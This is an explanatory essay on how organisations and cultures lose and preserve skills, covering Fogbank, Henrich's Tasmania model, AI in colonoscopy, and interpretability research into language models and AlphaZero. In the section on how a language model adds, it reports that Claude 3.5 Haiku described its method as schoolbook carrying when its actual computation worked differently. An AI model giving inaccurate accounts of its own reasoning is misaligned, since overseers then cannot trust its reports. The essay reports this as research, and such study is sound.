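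The programme recovered with help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder whose designers had stayed in practice. In 2003 the ministry agreed to add about £430 million and the contractor, BAE Systems, about £250 million. Lost skills explain only part of this extra cost. The ministry had also handed responsibility for the design to a contractor with little experience of that role and agreed a price before the design was mature, and the yard was adopting new design software. The American help suggests that an organisation can sometimes learn a lost skill from people who still have it, as the Glasgow physicists did with sapphire.

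### How institutions hold on to skills

Continuous production is the most direct protection against losing a skill, but it has to be fast enough. Benkard estimated from his model that if Lockheed had built about 20 aircraft every year instead of following market demand, average labour per aircraft would have been about 1% higher. Building a single aircraft model at 40 a year would have cut it by 15%. Slow, steady production preserves a skill, though below its peak level, and it needs buyers for the product.

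Apprenticeship preserves a skill when experienced workers retire, as long as the generations overlap. Carpenters at the Ise Shrine in Japan rebuild its main halls about every 20 years, so a person who helps as a novice can return as an experienced builder and teach the next group. A much longer interval would leave few people who had done the work before. Small or isolated societies may lose whole crafts because they have too few learners.

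Archives are a cheaper way to keep knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Los Alamos, whose scientists reported the Fogbank impurity, combines archives with teaching. Its National Security Research Center, a largely classified library, holds tens of millions of documents, films, drawings and other records, which its staff are digitising. The laboratory also runs an advanced course called TITANS, in which experienced weapons scientists train newer ones. This training has become more important since nuclear testing ended, because earlier designers learned their trade through the tests. Outsiders can't judge how well the programme works because of secrecy, but the combination is sensible, since a new designer who finds an old report in the library can ask a teacher why its author distrusted a particular result.

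Intel, the chip manufacturer, developed a different method for transferring a process from one factory to another, called "Copy Exactly!". Engineers at the receiving factory reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to details of the equipment, materials and pipework, unless there is a compelling reason not to. They then compare the two factories' measurements at several stages, from the behaviour of individual machines to the yield of finished chips. Engineers seek approval for any improvement to the process, then make the change at all the factories.

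Exact copying avoids the need to decide in advance which details matter, such as the impurity in Fogbank. It works best while a functioning factory is available to copy and measure. It is also expensive and discourages local improvements. Aircraft executives told Benkard that they too avoided changing a process once production had begun, even to make it more efficient, because changes upset the workers' routines.

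### Are the famous cases typical?

A list of famous failures can't show how often organisations lose skills, because a factory that resumes production after five years with little trouble seldom attracts an auditor or a journalist. Benkard mentions one less dramatic example in a footnote. Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The move in the middle of a production run was disastrous, but the move between two runs had minimal effects.

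The statistical studies partly avoid this problem because they include good months as well as bad ones, but economists still choose which industries to study. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented organisational forgetting in only three industries: aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three are labour-intensive and have high staff turnover, and he doubted that forgetting mattered in every industry where learning takes place. Bongers, for example, cites research that found most productivity gains in building the B-17 bomber came from improvements in the production system. Such gains may last even when individual workers leave.

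Skills in regular use are much safer than neglected ones. In the forgetting equation, each month's output replaces some of the skill that fades. Most organisations keep using the skills they need most, so they never have to recover a lost one such as Fogbank production. The danger is greatest for work that an organisation rarely needs but cannot do without, such as building a reactor or replacing part of an old weapon.

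### Skills that people leave to AI

People can also stop using a skill while still doing the job it belongs to. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied a possible example among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to examine the bowel. In late 2021, four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others.

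The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

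This is a reason for concern, but the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Even when the doctors used AI after its introduction, they found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, which was below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so the rate would probably have risen if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same.

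Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma, since three months is a short time for an expert to forget what one looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become used to AI may be less focused and less motivated when they work without it. A trial could help distinguish a change in attention from a loss of skill by randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, then withdrawing it and following their detection rates. If the rates recovered within days, the doctors had probably stopped looking as carefully, whereas a recovery that took months of practice would probably mean they had lost some of the skill.

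## How much does imperfect copying limit what a culture can keep?

A craft can decline even when every generation practises it daily and learns it from the last, because learners usually fall short of the people they imitate. In a large society, a few learners will by luck do better than their teachers, and the next generation can learn from them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich calculated how large a society has to be for these learners to make up for the usual losses.

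### Henrich's model

Suppose that *N* people learn a skill such as making arrows, and that a number *z* measures how good each of them is. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person, whose level is *z*ₕ. The change in average skill, Δ*z̄*, then has two parts:

Δ*z̄* = (*z*ₕ − *z̄*) + average copying error

The first part is the benefit of learning from the best person instead of an average one. The second is the change in skill during transmission, which is usually negative. Henrich derives both parts from the Price equation, a general formula that separates the effect of selection from changes during transmission.

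He assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result is *α* below the master's level, and *β* measures how widely the results vary. The long tail pulls the average above the most common result by *εβ*, where *ε* is about 0.577. The copying loss, which is how far the average learner falls below the master, is therefore *α* − *εβ*.

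The benefit of choosing the best teacher depends on *N*. If *N* people's skills follow a Gumbel curve with spread *β*, the best of them is expected to exceed the average by *β* ln *N*. Henrich uses the same *β* for both parts because in his model all the differences between people come from imperfect copying. Adding the two parts gives

Δ*z̄* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − *εβ*) = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

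Average skill stays level when this is zero, and rises only if

*N* > exp(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard the skill is to pass on. Raising it by 1 multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7. The table gives the threshold for four ratios, and the change in average skill per generation for two population sizes.

| *α*/*β* | People needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
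|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9*β* | +1.5*β* |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9*β* | +0.5*β* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9*β* | −0.5*β* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1*β* | −1.5*β* |

If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, though more slowly, while a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decline. A society can therefore lose its hardest crafts while it gets better at easier ones.

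A later article, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006), illustrates the ratio with a school of archery. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. Henrich sets *α* at 120 and *β* at 20, a ratio of 6. With these values, the best of the 1,000 should score about 180 and can replace the grandmaster, but the best of a class of 10 should score only about 88.

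However, the figures don't quite fit the description, because with a *β* of 20 only about a third of the class would score between 20 and 40. For most of them to score in that range, *β* would have to be about 13 or less, and the best of the 1,000 would then score about 127, which is worse than the grandmaster. Whether the school improves or declines depends on how far the best pupil stands above the rest, which is hard to measure in any real craft.

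### Setting the copying errors to zero

If the typical learner matches the master, *α* is zero, and average skill changes by *β*(*ε* + ln *N*). This is positive even when *N* is 1, so no population is too small to keep the skill. A single learner improves on average only because lucky gains are bigger than unlucky losses on the Gumbel curve. If gains and losses balanced, a single line of masters and pupils would hold steady on average.

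If *β* is also zero, every copy is identical to the original and the formula gives no change. People who started with unequal skills would all reach the level of the best in the first round and then stay there. This is what happens when an engineer copies a network's weights. Exact copying preserves skill but does not improve it. Improvement has to come from further learning or from selection among variants that arise in some other way.

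Variation is therefore useful in the model, even though it comes from mistakes. If every pupil fell short by the same amount, *β* would be zero and skill would fall by *α* in every generation, however many people there were. A teaching method that halved both *α* and *β* would halve the speed at which skill rose or fell, but it would not change the number of people needed to keep the skill, which depends only on the ratio of *α* to *β*. To let a smaller population keep a skill, a method has to reduce the typical shortfall (*α*) by a larger proportion than the variation (*β*).

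A saved original removes much of this conflict between accuracy and variety. In Henrich's model each generation replaces the one before, so pupils in a poor generation have no better master to go back to. Ten learners practising a skill with a ratio of 8 would lose, on average, about 5*β* in each generation. If they could always start from the best version anyone had achieved, they would improve on it only about once in 300 generations, but they would never fall below it. They could also experiment more boldly, because a failed attempt would waste only the time spent on it.

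### Tasmania

Henrich devised the model to explain a puzzle in the archaeology of Tasmania. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, across a 200-kilometre strait, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

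Some of the difference developed after the separation. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared a little earlier, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians refused to eat fish. Stone tools, by contrast, became somewhat finer.

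Henrich suggests that isolation reduced *N*, the number of people who could learn from one another. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, excludes children, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which leaves about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the elderly. By his formula, 800 people could maintain skills with ratios up to about 7.3. Nobody has measured the ratio for any Tasmanian tool, so this figure shows only that the explanation is possible. He assumes that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everybody else.

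It also offers a reason why the missing tools did not come back over thousands of years. A gifted person might reinvent a difficult technique, but in a population below the threshold, her pupils and their pupils would gradually lose it again.

A lack of need, which other archaeologists had proposed, seems a poor explanation on its own for why Tasmanians gave up these tools. Henrich compares them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who hunted similar animals in a similar climate, yet fished with nets and barbed spears and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. The Ona and Yahgan were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with groups further north. However, two regions can differ in many ways besides the number of learners.

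The evidence that Tasmanians ever fished is also disputed. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that Tasmanians would then have never developed fishing, rather than lost it, which would be just as puzzling.

### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read, an early critic, proposed in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that people may sensibly settle for a simpler tool when a better one takes too much practice to master. He also considered the values of *α* and *β* in Henrich's model unrealistic, and thought climate might explain the difference between Tasmania and the mainland.

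Henrich replied that a learner who has never seen a boomerang cannot know how hard it would be to learn to throw one. He also found that Read had raised Tasmania's value on a climate index from 12.62 to 19.12, a correction Read made for no other society. Henrich then made his own measure of technology by adding up the parts in a society's most complex tool in each of four categories. Climate predicted a score of 27.4 for Tasmania, which scored 7, and 14.6 for the Tiwi, who lived on two isolated islands off northern Australia and scored 6.

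Tasmania stands out in this comparison, but Henrich chose the measure during the dispute, and one of the island peoples, the Andaman Islanders, scored well above their predicted level. Henrich suggests that they may have learned from mainland Asia, citing a few mentions in Chinese, Japanese, Arab and European writings. Read (2012) later concluded that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing in Oceania supported the model. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, add that the model needs implausibly high levels of skill to work as claimed. The archery school, for example, keeps its standard only if at least one novice scores five times as much as a typical classmate.

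Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents and do not seek out the most skilled person in the population. In simulations where children copied only their parents, or everyone copied the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill.

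In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn from great elephant hunters. People may also overstate how much they learned from their parents. The anthropologist Robert Aunger found that adults' food taboos in the Congo Basin often differed from their parents', even though people said they had learned them at home.

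Henrich had already included parents in his 2004 article. If a share *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, he multiplies the whole formula by *p*:

Δ*z̄* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)]

Henrich and colleagues argue that the model still works when only a few people copy experts, because *p* affects the size of the change but not its direction. But this formula reduces the loss along with the gain, which means that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lost as much as other learners, *p* would shrink only the benefit of choosing the best teacher, to roughly *pβ* ln *N*. With half the learners copying their parents and a ratio of 7, the number of people needed would rise from 616 to about 380,000. Population size would still matter, but hardly any prehistoric society could have kept such a skill. The threshold therefore depends heavily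 on how well parents teach.

Vaesen and colleagues also question whether people abandon a craft when they become worse at it. If a village loses some of its best fishers and its daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90, it may keep the nets and practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues answer that some tools fail completely when people lose a single part of the skill. A bow, for example, is useless to someone who has forgotten how to make a bowstring. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one happens presumably depends on the tool.

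Vaesen and colleagues also object to the Tasmanian example itself. Under the model, a shrinking population should lose its hardest skills first, but they write that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Tasmanians had made these by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface, which was easier than much of what they went on doing, such as weaving baskets, building bark canoes and stringing necklaces of pierced shells. Henrich's 2004 article offers a partial answer. People probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, and sewing a fitted garment may have been the difficult part. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and the case remains weak support for the theory.

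Comparisons of many societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two supported an effect of population size. One covered 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania, and the other covered 45 small food-producing societies on several continents. Four of the other six found a link only with environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues object that the six unfavourable studies include several with overlapping data and one with no statistical test. They also point out that a census does not measure *N*, because people learn from neighbouring groups. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can explain a contrary case by supposing unrecorded contacts.

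### Experiments on groups and teachers

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown contacts because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people played a computer game. The players first saw demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. A well-made net earned more than an arrowhead. Over a series of rounds the players chose which to make, and they could see how well others in their group had done and copy them. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep making both tools. Small groups were more likely to end up making only the arrowhead.

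In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers each learner had in two experiments. In the first, people learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, and each generation passed its methods to the next. Skill improved over ten generations when learners could study the work of five people from the previous generation, but not when they could study the work of only one. The second began with people trained to tie a set of difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had one teacher.

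The picture experiment supports the idea that access to more people helps, but not necessarily for Henrich's reason. The learners combined what they picked up from several teachers, whereas in his model everyone copies a single expert. Both studies also used groups far smaller than the populations of hundreds or thousands that the formula concerns, so they cannot confirm a particular threshold.

Having more people to copy does not always improve a skill. For *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues asked 543 people to make paper aeroplanes. The planes flew further from one generation to the next when participants could examine only one earlier plane. They did not improve when participants could examine planes by two or four earlier participants, even though better designs were then available. The researchers suspect that the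 extra designs overloaded people's memories and made the best one harder to copy.

Choosing the right teacher seems especially important for difficult skills. In a 2022 *Science* study, Bill Thompson and colleagues asked 3,450 people to sort a hidden sequence of numbers. The participants passed their methods on through 12 generations in 20 separate populations. Some discovered very efficient methods, which often survived when learners could choose whom to learn from. When learners had no choice, the efficient methods frequently died out, and the populations settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on. This is good evidence that people replace a hard skill with a simpler one when they cannot pass the hard one on reliably, at least when only the task itself gives them a reason to persist.

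Outside the laboratory, the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied Tongan women who were learning a weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, he found that the learners' skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and his estimates of *α* and *β* suggested that the skill could decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

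### Retention or invention?

People in these experiments mostly worked on a single skill, but a culture has to keep many. Suppose a society invents *m* new techniques in each generation and retains a fraction *f* of those it already has. The number of techniques levels off at *m*/(1 − *f*), where the society gains as many in each generation as it loses. Doubling the rate of invention doubles this total. Raising *f* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten, because each technique then lasts ten times as long on average.

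Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). In their simulations, people could invent new techniques, modify old ones or combine two into a third, and they could fail to pass a technique on. Small improvements in the accuracy of transmission were enough to turn a static culture into one that kept accumulating techniques. Combining and modifying techniques had a smaller effect, and new inventions mattered very little.

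In Lewis and Laland's model, invention and copying are separate processes, so people can copy faithfully and still try something new, and every technique that survives is available for new combinations. Accurate copying therefore does not reduce variety as it can in Henrich's model, where most improvements begin as copying errors. Real crafts probably improve in both ways, since an apprentice may improve a method by misunderstanding it or by mastering it and then experimenting.

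Claes Andersson, Read's co-author, applied a similar idea to the Stone Age in *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria* (2011). For hundreds of thousands of years, people made much the same kinds of stone tool. Andersson proposed that they were limited by how much they could retain rather than how much they could invent. If inventions had been rare but permanent, tools should have become slowly and steadily more complex. A long plateau makes more sense if people kept losing the techniques that were hardest to pass on. Archaeologists cannot easily confirm this, because people may have been inventive with wood, hide and fibre, which usually rot.

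Andersson's view is compatible with Read's claim that population size does not drive complexity. A small group whose members teach patiently and have plenty of time to practise may keep difficult skills that a large group without these advantages may lose.

### Writing, schools and machines

Modern societies have changed almost every part of Henrich's model. A printed book can preserve a procedure word for word, so learners no longer need to live at the same time as the person who devised it. But readers still have to turn the words into a skill, and the physicists who tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone all failed. Writing has largely removed the limit for theorems, recipes and measurements, but has relaxed it much less for know-how that people cannot describe.

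Schools reduce the typical shortfall by giving pupils time to practise and by correcting their mistakes. They also teach basic skills such as reading and arithmetic to so many people that the loss of any one teacher hardly matters. No plausible fall in population would leave a modern country without people who can multiply. Examinations can reduce useful variation if they reward only the approved method, but pupils who know that method can still depart from it later.

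Machines let people use skills they do not have. The owner of a computer-controlled lathe can cut the same accurate screw thread repeatedly without a machinist's manual skill. But somebody still has to design, build and repair the lathe, so some of the skill moves to a smaller group of specialists.

The limit still applies mainly because of specialisation. Several billion people are alive, but only those who learn a particular skill count towards *N*, and very few people have ever made Fogbank or measured the Q of sapphire. By Henrich's formula, a workshop of 20 people could maintain only skills with a ratio up to about 3.6. Specialists can keep harder skills than this suggests because, as Vaesen and colleagues point out, they have more time to practise the few skills they need. But they can still lose those skills when many of them retire at once or, as happened in factories, when production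 stops for a time.

Computers have recently begun to produce new skills as well as store them. In a 2025 experiment, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people could learn problem-solving strategies from a machine and pass them on to other people. Successive generations of participants preserved a strategy that people seldom found for themselves, provided that they could learn it and it had a clear advantage. A strategy too difficult for people to learn would have to stay in the machine, where its survival would not depend on how many people could copy it.

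## Do a model's weights hold skill that nobody can put into words?

Computers have long stored skills that people could put into words. A pocket calculator adds correctly because engineers built the rules of addition into its circuits. A network's weights hold something closer to a craftsman's unspoken know-how if nobody gave the network its method for a task as rules, and neither the network nor its makers can fully describe that method.

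A network's skill can be put fully into words, in the more useful sense, if someone can describe its method briefly enough for a person to understand it and predict what the network will do. The makers can always print out the weights, which together with the network's formula determine everything it does, but the printout would explain its skill no better than a list of every nerve impulse in a cyclist's legs would explain riding. Whether such a description exists can change as researchers investigate, just as motion studies can put part of a bodily skill into words.

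Before such an investigation, a model's developers usually know very little about how it performs a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### How a language model adds

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

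To add 36 and 59, the model did two things in parallel. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another group handled only the last digits, and had in effect stored the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two groups give the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers had found no sign of it in the model's computation. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, and separately learns to do arithmetic as training adjusts its weights. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method. Polanyi's cyclist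 similarly rides well with a wrong theory of balance.

Nobody taught the model its method of addition. Its training text presumably described carrying many times, which makes it more striking that the model adds in another way. The feature for 6 plus 9 also became active where a teacher would not think to mention addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped to predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, because earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also helped to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

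The model's makers can now describe much of its method, although the model itself could not. Nobody could put this skill into words until somebody examined the model, and the description is still incomplete and may not apply to other models. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles, like months arranged around a clock face.

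Addition is also an unusually easy skill to investigate, because everyone agrees on the right answer and mathematicians understand the possible methods. Researchers have much less to guide them when they study how a model identifies a badly written paragraph.

### Which internal states can a model report?

A model that explains one of its methods wrongly might still be able to report other things about its own processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that several Claude models can put into words. They measured how a small change in the model's state at one point in a text affects its final state, from which it produces words, at that point and later ones:

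*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*t*) is the state in one of the model's layers at position *t*, and the average covers a thousand texts. The researchers used *J* to find, for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the direction of change that makes the model more likely to produce it. Averaging picks out states that make the model more likely to mention a concept whatever the topic. The researchers call the states built from a few of these directions the J-space.

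In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Yet when the researchers swapped this part for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

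The experiment shows that a model can hold a great deal of information about a concept in a form that has almost no direct effect on what it reports. It doesn't show that a model can talk about only 6% or 7% of its skill, because that figure describes how the model represents single concepts, and nobody knows how to measure a skill as a percentage of variance.

Another experiment shows a model using such information. The researchers gave it passages broken into lines of roughly equal length and had it continue the text. To break its own lines in the right place, the model has to track how many characters a line contains. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Changing any count in the forties there to one in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same change now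 shifted its answer to 65.

So the model could use the count without having it in a form it could report, and could put it into that form when a question required it. Similarly, an expert may act on something she hasn't noticed until a colleague asks about it, and an organisation might recover such knowledge by asking the right questions. However, knowing that a line has 46 characters is different from knowing how one counted them, and the experiment did not test whether the model could describe its procedure.

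When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space at successively later layers. These are the steps a pupil might write down. But the addition study suggests that the model's own account of how it gets from 4 and 17 to 21 could be wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space to see which abilities depended on it. Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Anthropic reports that speaking fluently and recalling simple facts do not depend on the J-space either.

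The method mostly detects concepts that have a one-word name, so it may miss some of a model's reportable states. Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Still, the results support the view that language models do much of their routine work through states they do not report, even when they could state some of the facts involved.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

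A language model learns from text that people wrote, so someone may already have described any method it uses. This concern doesn't apply to AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of what AlphaZero had learned and teach it to four leading grandmasters.

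They represented a chess concept as a direction in the network's internal state. To find one, they looked for the simplest direction that scored higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along a worse line from its search. This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. They checked whether another network that lacked a concept could learn it from positions illustrating it. To exclude ideas that people already had, they also kept only concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

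The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions chosen to illustrate three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. Finally, they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four grandmasters scored higher after seeing AlphaZero's moves, rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. But the samples were small. Three players had about 12 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth had 16 and gained only one correct answer. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier, so it can't show exactly how much the players learned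 from the machine.

Their comments are still informative. In one position, a grandmaster had moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. After seeing this, he explained that the provoked pawn gave White a target for an attack and made one of Black's plans less effective. He worked out the reason from an example without being told, much as Polanyi's pupil discovers what the teacher cannot say, and then put it into words.

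Some of AlphaZero's skill can therefore be made explicit, at least when the learner already knows nearly as much about chess as anyone alive. But Schut and colleagues taught the concepts by demonstration and did not translate them into general rules. The players also did not always trust what they had learned. In their notes on the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. A grandmaster who has learned a few concepts still cannot search through positions as AlphaZero does, so most of the program's strength is not passed on.

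### How people's skill gets into weights

AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, but a network has to learn most human skills from records of people at work, such as letters, medical images with doctors' diagnoses, or video of someone's hands. Developers train the network to predict what the skilled person did in each situation. If good practitioners respond to a pattern that none of them has described, training can still adjust the weights so that the network responds to it too, as long as the record includes both the pattern and the response.

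The best-known workplace example comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' technical questions by text chat for a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI system that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on records of earlier chats, along with their outcomes and which agents were the top performers, so those agents did not have to explain what made them good.

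Agents with access to the system resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was roughly 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the system performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

We would expect this if the system had learned some of what veterans know and passed it on to novices. Weaker agents' messages also became more like those of stronger agents. But the underlying language model had already learned from a vast amount of other text, and the system could point agents to technical documents, so some of the improvement may have come from those sources rather than from the veterans' unspoken skill.

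The software sometimes failed, so the researchers could check whether agents had learned anything themselves. During these outages, agents who had used the system for some time still worked faster than they had before it arrived. The gain in speed was larger among those who had followed its suggestions closely. By contrast, when the Polish doctors worked without AI, they found fewer adenomas than they had before their clinics introduced it. The results may differ because a suggested reply gives an agent a worked example to remember and adapt, whereas a box around a polyp means the doctor doesn't have to look for it.

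In this case, skill passed from experienced agents into chat records, then into the model's weights, and then to novices. The chats recorded part of what the experienced agents knew, the system learned part of what the chats contained, and the novices learned part of what the system suggested. Copying the weights is the only exact step. Once the weights exist, a company can give every new agent the same suggestions without asking the experienced agents to teach them.

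### Knowledge that is local or leaves no record

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say AI weakens this argument. They expect a growing share of such knowledge to end up in databases and model weights, where it can be "centrally stored, copied, and recombined at negligible marginal cost".

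They say this makes knowledge "codifiable", which could mislead, because codifying a skill normally means writing it down. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields ran its shops with a system that told managers when to mix dough and which varieties to bake, and people had to supply the rules. The customer-support system needed no such rules. Its developers made the veterans' skill transferable without putting it into words, which matters more than making written instructions cheaper to store.

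Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model assumes that a manager's local knowledge either cannot move at all or can move to headquarters completely. In practice, only some of it will move. A shop's sales records show that a customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but they may show nothing about someone who looked at the shelves and left. An engineer who hears an odd noise and decides not to start a machine may leave no record either. If her decisions are recorded but the noise is not, a network trained on them might learn to rely on a coincidence, such as the time of day, to predict when she leaves the machine off.

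Companies that want to preserve a skill in weights therefore have to decide what to record before they know what matters, the same difficulty as with the Fogbank impurity. But a network can search through far more seemingly irrelevant detail than a person could.

Rare situations are another difficulty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that language models learn uncommon facts poorly, and that people often need fewer examples. Yet the customer-support agents gained most from AI on moderately rare problems. One agent might see such a problem once a year, but the records of thousands of agents contained enough cases to learn from. Pooling records stops helping when a situation is so unusual that hardly anyone has met it, and an old expert's memory may then be the only source.

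Local knowledge also goes out of date. A supplier may close or customers' tastes may change, and the person on the spot usually notices first. Exact copying preserves what the network learned from last year's records, so somebody has to keep recording new knowledge and retraining the network. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may have less reason to develop their own skills if economic control is centralised. If they are right, fewer people will produce the expert records that later networks could learn from.

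### Can robots store bodily skill?

Physical skill seems the hardest kind to put into weights, because little of it appears in text. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention folding laundry, buttoning a shirt and throwing a curve ball as things people still do more reliably than machines. Robotics companies get around the lack of text by having people operate robot arms remotely while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. They then train a network to produce suitable movements from images and a spoken or written instruction.

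In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model has to adjust the robot's movements to what the robot's cameras show, because replaying a recorded movement would fail as soon as somebody moved a cup. Nobody writes a rule for each adjustment.

But demonstrations were not enough to make the robots reliable. In November 2025 the company described a later version, π\*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts and from people who took over when it made mistakes. The robots made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry in real homes. On some of the hardest tasks, this extra training more than doubled the number they completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The developers can then copy the trained model into another robot, which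 needs no practice of its own if its body and surroundings are similar enough.

Even robots rarely have identical bodies. When Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, it reported that tasks demonstrated on one type of robot could carry over to robots of a different shape. This suggests that some of what the network learns is about the task itself rather than a particular set of motors.

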